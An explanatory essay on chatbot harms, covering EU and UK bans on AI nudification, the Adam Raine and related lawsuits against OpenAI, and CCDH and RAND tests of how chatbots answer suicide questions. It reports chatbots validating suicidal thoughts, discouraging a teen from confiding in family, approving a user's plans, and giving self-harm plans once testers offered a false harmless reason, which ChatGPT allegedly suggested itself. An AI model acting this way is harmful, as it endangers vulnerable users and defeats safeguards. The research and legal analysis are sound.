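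England and Wales made it a crime to share fake intimate images in January 2024, and to make or request them in February 2026, so a person there can now commit an offence before anyone else sees the image. The law on sexual images of children has long covered making and possessing them as well as sharing them, and it applies to computer-made images that look like photographs. Britain has also banned adapting AI models to produce child abuse images and distributing such models. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian account of The Guardian's reporting, developing such a model is punishable by up to five years in prison.

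The EU's ban took effect on December 2, 2026, as an amendment to its AI Act. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexually explicit material showing an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A company breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks the law if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and repeatable without major technical changes and the company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

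Those conditions matter for jailbreaks because the law requires companies to plan for foreseeable misuse and to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A company that left a well-known, easily copied jailbreak unfixed for months would probably be at legal risk. It would have a better defense if one skilled attacker had succeeded once and the company had quickly fixed the flaw. Regulators and courts have yet to decide how much protection is adequate, and the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

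The ban is narrower than some headlines suggest. The AI Act's rules for users apply only to those acting professionally, so a man who makes a fake nude at home falls under his own country's criminal law instead. An EU directive gives most member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing such fakes. The ban also covers only material showing intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, and the US law has a similar limit. Many of the Grok images showed people in swimwear, so they may fall outside both laws.

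Platforms have separate duties. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). Many users find these tools through app stores and search engines, so pressure on those platforms could work even when the toolmaker is abroad or hard to identify.

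That afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported by NewsIreland.EU. The tenth, which came under Estonian law, appeared to be offline. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but until regulators shut down the other nine, people whom a mainstream chatbot refuses can still use them.

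## Harm to the person who asks

Sometimes a chatbot's answer endangers the person who asked for it. If that person got past a refusal to obtain the answer, they defeated a safeguard that could have protected them. (In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988. In the UK and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123.)

Correct information about self-harm is most dangerous to someone who intends to use it. Some jailbreaks cause errors in a chatbot's answers, but these offer little protection, because a person who acts on wrong information can still be badly injured.

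A wrong answer can hurt anyone who trusts it. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In a suit described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive.

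A chatbot can also harm someone who is unwell by agreeing with them, even if it supplies no information. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A filter that looks for dangerous facts could miss such a conversation.

### The same answer for different readers

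Whether a chatbot answers or refuses makes little difference to a healthy adult who asks how much of a common medicine is dangerous, perhaps after watching a crime drama. The adult will probably forget the answer by the next day, or be mildly annoyed if the chatbot refuses.

Teenagers are more likely than adults to act on impulse, and they have less experience to check a chatbot's answer against. A 13-year-old in the early stages of an eating disorder may follow a rapid weight-loss plan that an adult might dismiss.

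People who use drugs often intend to take them regardless of a chatbot's answer. A plain warning that two substances are dangerous together could save their lives, and a refusal leaves them to guess or ask a friend. A personal dosing plan is much riskier, because a chatbot has no way to measure what is in a street drug or how much a particular person can tolerate. A dose stated confidently may also make someone less careful.

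Practical information about suicide methods is most dangerous to people at risk of suicide. Many suicidal crises are short, so anything that delays a person can save their life. The fact that the information is already public is therefore a particularly weak reason for a chatbot to give it to them. But a curt refusal could leave them feeling turned away, and they may be the people who would benefit most from a good conversation.

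Often only the rest of the conversation can show a chatbot which of these readers is asking.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he had started using ChatGPT the year before for help with schoolwork, and over months and thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*).

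The complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated a user's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific information about suicide methods, according to Edelson (2026), his parents' law firm. The model was GPT-4o, which critics had faulted for flattering its users.

OpenAI replied in court on November 25, 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the company called the teenager's death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed that it was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argued that he had broken its terms of use, deliberately worked around its safeguards and repeatedly disguised his intentions. It also said ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

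OpenAI's filing also says Raine told ChatGPT that he had had several significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so any fair account should include these facts. They don't settle whether ChatGPT made things worse, since a bad conversation may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

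Outsiders can't judge which account is more accurate, because OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI says the family's complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. Without the transcripts, the figure of 100 referrals is hard to interpret. If "thousands" of interactions means at least 2,000, then 100 referrals would be at most one in every 20. Timing matters too, since one referral at the right moment could matter more than dozens at other times.

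### Whether a false reason is a jailbreak

If ChatGPT gave Adam information that it would ordinarily have refused to give him, this was a jailbreak in the sense used here, whatever state he was in. But the term describes only what happened to the safeguard, not who was to blame, and a distressed teenager who gives a false reason differs from an attacker in several ways.

A teenager in crisis who misleads a chatbot is hiding something about himself, much as he might tell a teacher that he is fine, whereas an attacker is trying to defeat a safeguard that protects other people. People with suicidal thoughts often conceal them, and doctors expect this, so a safeguard that works only when suicidal users are candid will not protect many of the people who most need it.

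It also matters whether the reason was believable. When a harmless explanation comes in the first message of a conversation, the chatbot has no earlier messages to weigh against it. The same explanation is much less convincing from someone who has spent months describing suicidal thoughts. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems detected Adam mentioning suicide more than 200 times and ChatGPT mentioning it 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The first count suggests that the warning signs were plain enough for software to find. The second may include messages urging him to get help, so it doesn't measure encouragement.

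OpenAI's defense has the same difficulty. If ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, it responded to signs of danger each time, which makes it awkward for the company to cite those referrals as evidence of care while arguing that he hid the danger. He may still have misled ChatGPT at other moments, and the transcripts may show that he did.

The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the idea for the false reason came from ChatGPT, which had mentioned circumstances in which it could answer. If the transcripts confirm this, the comparison with an attacker is even weaker, because ChatGPT showed a child how to get past its own safeguard.

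Someone can technically jailbreak a chatbot by giving it a false reason for a request without being anything like a hacker. A company can reasonably ban an attacker, but with a suicidal teenager, it would make more sense for the model to stop accepting new explanations once the conversation has shown serious signs of danger, and to keep steering him toward people who can help.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

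Earlier in August 2025, CCDH, the campaign group that later tested chatbots on violence, published a test of how ChatGPT treats vulnerable teenagers. According to O'Brien and Ortutay, the group's researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, getting drunk or high, and hiding an eating disorder.

When researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) asked ChatGPT about risky behavior, it typically warned them against it. But once they gave a false, harmless-sounding reason for asking, it produced detailed, personalized plans for drug use, very low-calorie diets or self-injury. It also wrote farewell letters to family and friends with little prompting. When CCDH repeated its requests on a larger scale, it classed 53 percent of 1,200 answers as harmful.

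These barely counted as jailbreaks, since a child could have come up with the same excuses. The results also suggest that Adam needed no special skill to do what OpenAI says he did. A warning offers little protection when a plan follows it, although some readers may stop at the warning.

The test had limits. CCDH, which campaigns for tighter rules, chose the requests and judged which answers were harmful. The researchers were adults pretending to be children, so the test can't show how many real 13-year-olds would have asked such questions or followed the answers. They also didn't try the same requests on a search engine, although a search couldn't have produced a plan or letter written for a particular child.

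A second study came out on the day the Raines sued. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, with advice from psychiatrists and psychologists, wrote 30 questions about suicide and ranked them by how much an answer could endanger the person asking. They rated a question about national statistics as low risk and a request for instructions as high risk. They then put the questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

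ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all regularly refused the six most dangerous questions and generally told the user to call a crisis line or talk to a friend or professional. They were inconsistent on slightly less direct questions. O'Brien and Ortutay report that ChatGPT consistently answered some questions that McBain thought should have been red flags, and that Claude answered some of them too. Gemini was the least likely to answer anything about suicide, even basic statistics, and McBain suggested that Google might have "gone overboard".

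The two tests conflict less than they seem to. RAND's researchers asked single questions and gave no false reasons, while CCDH's researchers persisted. RAND also didn't rate the quality of the answers or test long conversations, where the Raines say the harm happened. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". A chatbot could therefore do well on RAND's questions and still fail someone who had talked to it for months.

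Both tests used models from 2025, so neither is a good guide to how often today's chatbots would fail. Common Sense Media more recently found that ChatGPT's protections for teenagers did not work as advertised, which is a better reason to doubt current safeguards.

### Who is responsible

OpenAI argues that the user bears responsibility. It first cites its rules, which forbid both bypassing safeguards and using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer. In its filing, quoted by Futurism, the company attributes any harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

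This argument is much stronger for a capable adult. Someone who lies to get dangerous information, ignores repeated warnings and then acts on it has made a series of choices. A company also can't check what hundreds of millions of people tell it about themselves. If courts held it liable whenever a user lied, it would have good reason to refuse anyone who mentioned suicide. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and co-author of the RAND study, said that a company's cautious lawyers might want such refusals, but that this would be the wrong result.

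The argument is much weaker when applied to a 16-year-old in crisis. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm can protect OpenAI in court, but it is unlikely to stop a suicidal person. US law also generally lets minors cancel contracts, so OpenAI's terms may count for less against a child than against an adult. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called it amazing that the company would accuse Adam of violating its terms.

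The case for holding OpenAI responsible depends mostly on what it knew and what it could have done. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. The Raines also allege, according to Bloomberg Law, that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted text and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI can't easily argue that it was unable to intervene.

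It is less obvious whether the company should have ended the conversations. A person who is cut off during a crisis may feel abandoned, and may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. Short of that, the company could, for example, have refused all practical information for the rest of the conversation or offered to connect him with a crisis counselor.

Mehrotra compared chatbots with doctors, who must intervene if they believe a patient is at high risk, even against the patient's wishes. Chatbots have no such duty, and he said they mostly tell the person to call a hotline. Few people would want a chatbot that could have them detained, but a company that lets its chatbot become a teenager's closest confidant has taken on more responsibility than a search engine company has, even if it never intended to.

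The user and the company can share responsibility for the harm. OpenAI's own wording, that misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part", allows for this, and courts often divide responsibility between the parties. Based on what is publicly known, it seems unreasonable to assign most of it to a 16-year-old whose distress OpenAI's systems had allegedly been recording for months. The sealed transcripts could change that judgment.

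### The lawsuits

The Raines' suit was the first of many. Seven more followed in November 2025 (Batt and Dinçer, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits from several California counties so that one court could handle them together (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026).

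The users in these cases are not all young. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court motion covering eight of them. Five of those eight involved deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In August Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceedings, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on December 1. The court has not yet decided whether ChatGPT was defective or contributed to any of the deaths.

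One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that left him believing life was suffering. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that two words connected with living well came up 32 times in three sessions. The lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. The lack of a known history doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the only or main cause, because people close to a teenager can't always see what he is going through. The family doesn't claim that he had to trick the chatbot into anything.

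The suits differ in how they say the harmful output came about:

| Suit | Outcome for the user | How the output allegedly came about |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Died at 16 | Parents blame ChatGPT's design; OpenAI says he bypassed safeguards |
| Habib | Died at 15 | ChatGPT raised dark themes unprompted |
| Woman with epilepsy | Died | ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medicine |
| Florida pastor | Survived a blood clot | ChatGPT gave inaccurate medical advice |
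| Man with bipolar disorder | Survived | ChatGPT lacked safeguards and reinforced his delusions |
| Eight US states | Not about one user | ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage harm; some safeguards were easy to get round |

Of the private suits in the table, only Raine involves a public dispute about a bypass. In the others, the plaintiffs mainly complain that ChatGPT gave harmful answers too freely. If they are right, OpenAI could fix every known jailbreak without preventing most of the alleged harm.

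On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. This should be easier to prove than a family's claim that ChatGPT contributed to a death, because it depends largely on what the company said and knew. OpenAI replies that it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups.

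### OpenAI's legal defenses

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The Raines rely on one test of a defect: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to show that OpenAI was negligent, which is usually harder.

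In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling on a similar question, allowed most of a suit against Character.AI and Google over a 14-year-old's suicide to go ahead (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). She held that the Character.AI app could count as a product for the purposes of the suit, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and her ruling doesn't bind a California state court.

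OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the law does not apply because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output. His reading seems more natural, since no other user wrote the answers Adam received. OpenAI's best reply is probably that a model's output depends heavily on what its user types, but a person's reply also depends heavily on what they are asked.

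Whether free speech protects chatbot makers from liability is a harder question. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* includes the argument that creators shouldn't be liable when a tiny fraction of their audience does something harmful. That principle rightly protects novelists and songwriters, but a chatbot, unlike a novel, composes each reply for one person, who may just have described being suicidal. Mary Anne Franks of George Washington University points out that the law doesn't protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves.

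In another ruling, on April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg in California refused to pause a suit over the suicide of a man who had killed his mother, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. OpenAI had wanted the case to wait for a state suit over the mother's death. The decision was procedural, but it means a second court may consider whether ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide.

### Searching and chatting in a crisis

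For people in crisis too, chatbots are usually compared with search engines. Google puts a crisis line at the top of its results for many searches about suicide. Below it, the user sees separate pages, often including some from charities and health services, and can tell who runs them. A chatbot may also give a crisis number, but the number scrolls out of sight as the conversation continues.

Forums offer contact with other people, some of whom have been through the same thing and recovered. A stranger there may notice that someone is in trouble. But some forums encourage suicide and can be much worse than a chatbot. A search engine can lead people to those forums, so it is not a perfectly safe baseline.

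Conversations with a chatbot are private and can go on for months, and the chatbot tends to say what the user wants to hear. With a search engine, the user starts more or less afresh each time and never gets a reply saying that he is right to feel hopeless. Zane Shamblin died at 23, and his family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT responded to his plans with approval on the morning of his death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the exchange.

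The same features can also help. A person who is ashamed to call a hotline may be willing to type to a chatbot at three in the morning, and a patient reply that urges them to wake a friend may do more good than a hotline number. Mehrotra believes that far more Americans now turn to chatbots than to mental health specialists for guidance. If most of those conversations go well, chatbots could be reducing suicides overall while making things worse for some users. Lawsuits can't show whether this is happening, because they cover only the conversations that went badly.

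The best direct comparison concerns ordinary illness, not suicide. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35 percent, no better than the group without them.

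The gap arose partly because participants left out important details or didn't act on good suggestions. Somebody in crisis may well leave out even more. But the participants were imagining an illness, had no reason to lie and weren't forming an attachment to the chatbot, so the study can't show how a suicidal teenager would fare.

Researchers can't ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot that might encourage them. They could have actors play the same distressed characters over several weeks, some using a search engine and others a chatbot, and ask clinicians to rate everything each character saw. This would show which tool gives more dangerous information and which is better at directing people to help, but not how many deaths either one prevents or causes.

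### Protections for minors

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and make it easier for users to reach emergency services. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and get an alert if the company detects signs of acute distress.

These alerts address the secrecy that can make a conversation dangerous, but they work only if a parent has set up the link, and a teenager can avoid them by opening another account or using a different chatbot. An alert can also do harm if the parent is the source of the distress, and some teenagers may stop confiding in anyone if they know a parent could be alerted.

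OpenAI has also developed software that estimates a user's age, to give teenagers stricter settings without relying on the birthday they enter. At the error rate that counted against adult mode, one minor in ten, the software would give adult settings to 100,000 of every million teenagers. Asking everyone for identity documents would catch more of them, but adults would then have to identify themselves before asking about drugs or depression, and some would stop asking.

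Character.AI went further and in November 2025 stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. This removes the long, intimate chats at the center of several lawsuits, but only on one service and only for users the company correctly identifies as under 18. In Tech Justice Law's statement, Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, asks what purpose it serves to let chatbots engage with children at all.

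A company could drop the features that make a chatbot feel like a friend and still let teenagers use it for homework and for questions they are too embarrassed to ask an adult. But stricter settings for minors would not have protected the three adults among the five people who died in the early San Francisco cases. An adult in crisis needs much the same protection as a teenager, and gets it only if the chatbot responds to the conversation as well as the user's age.
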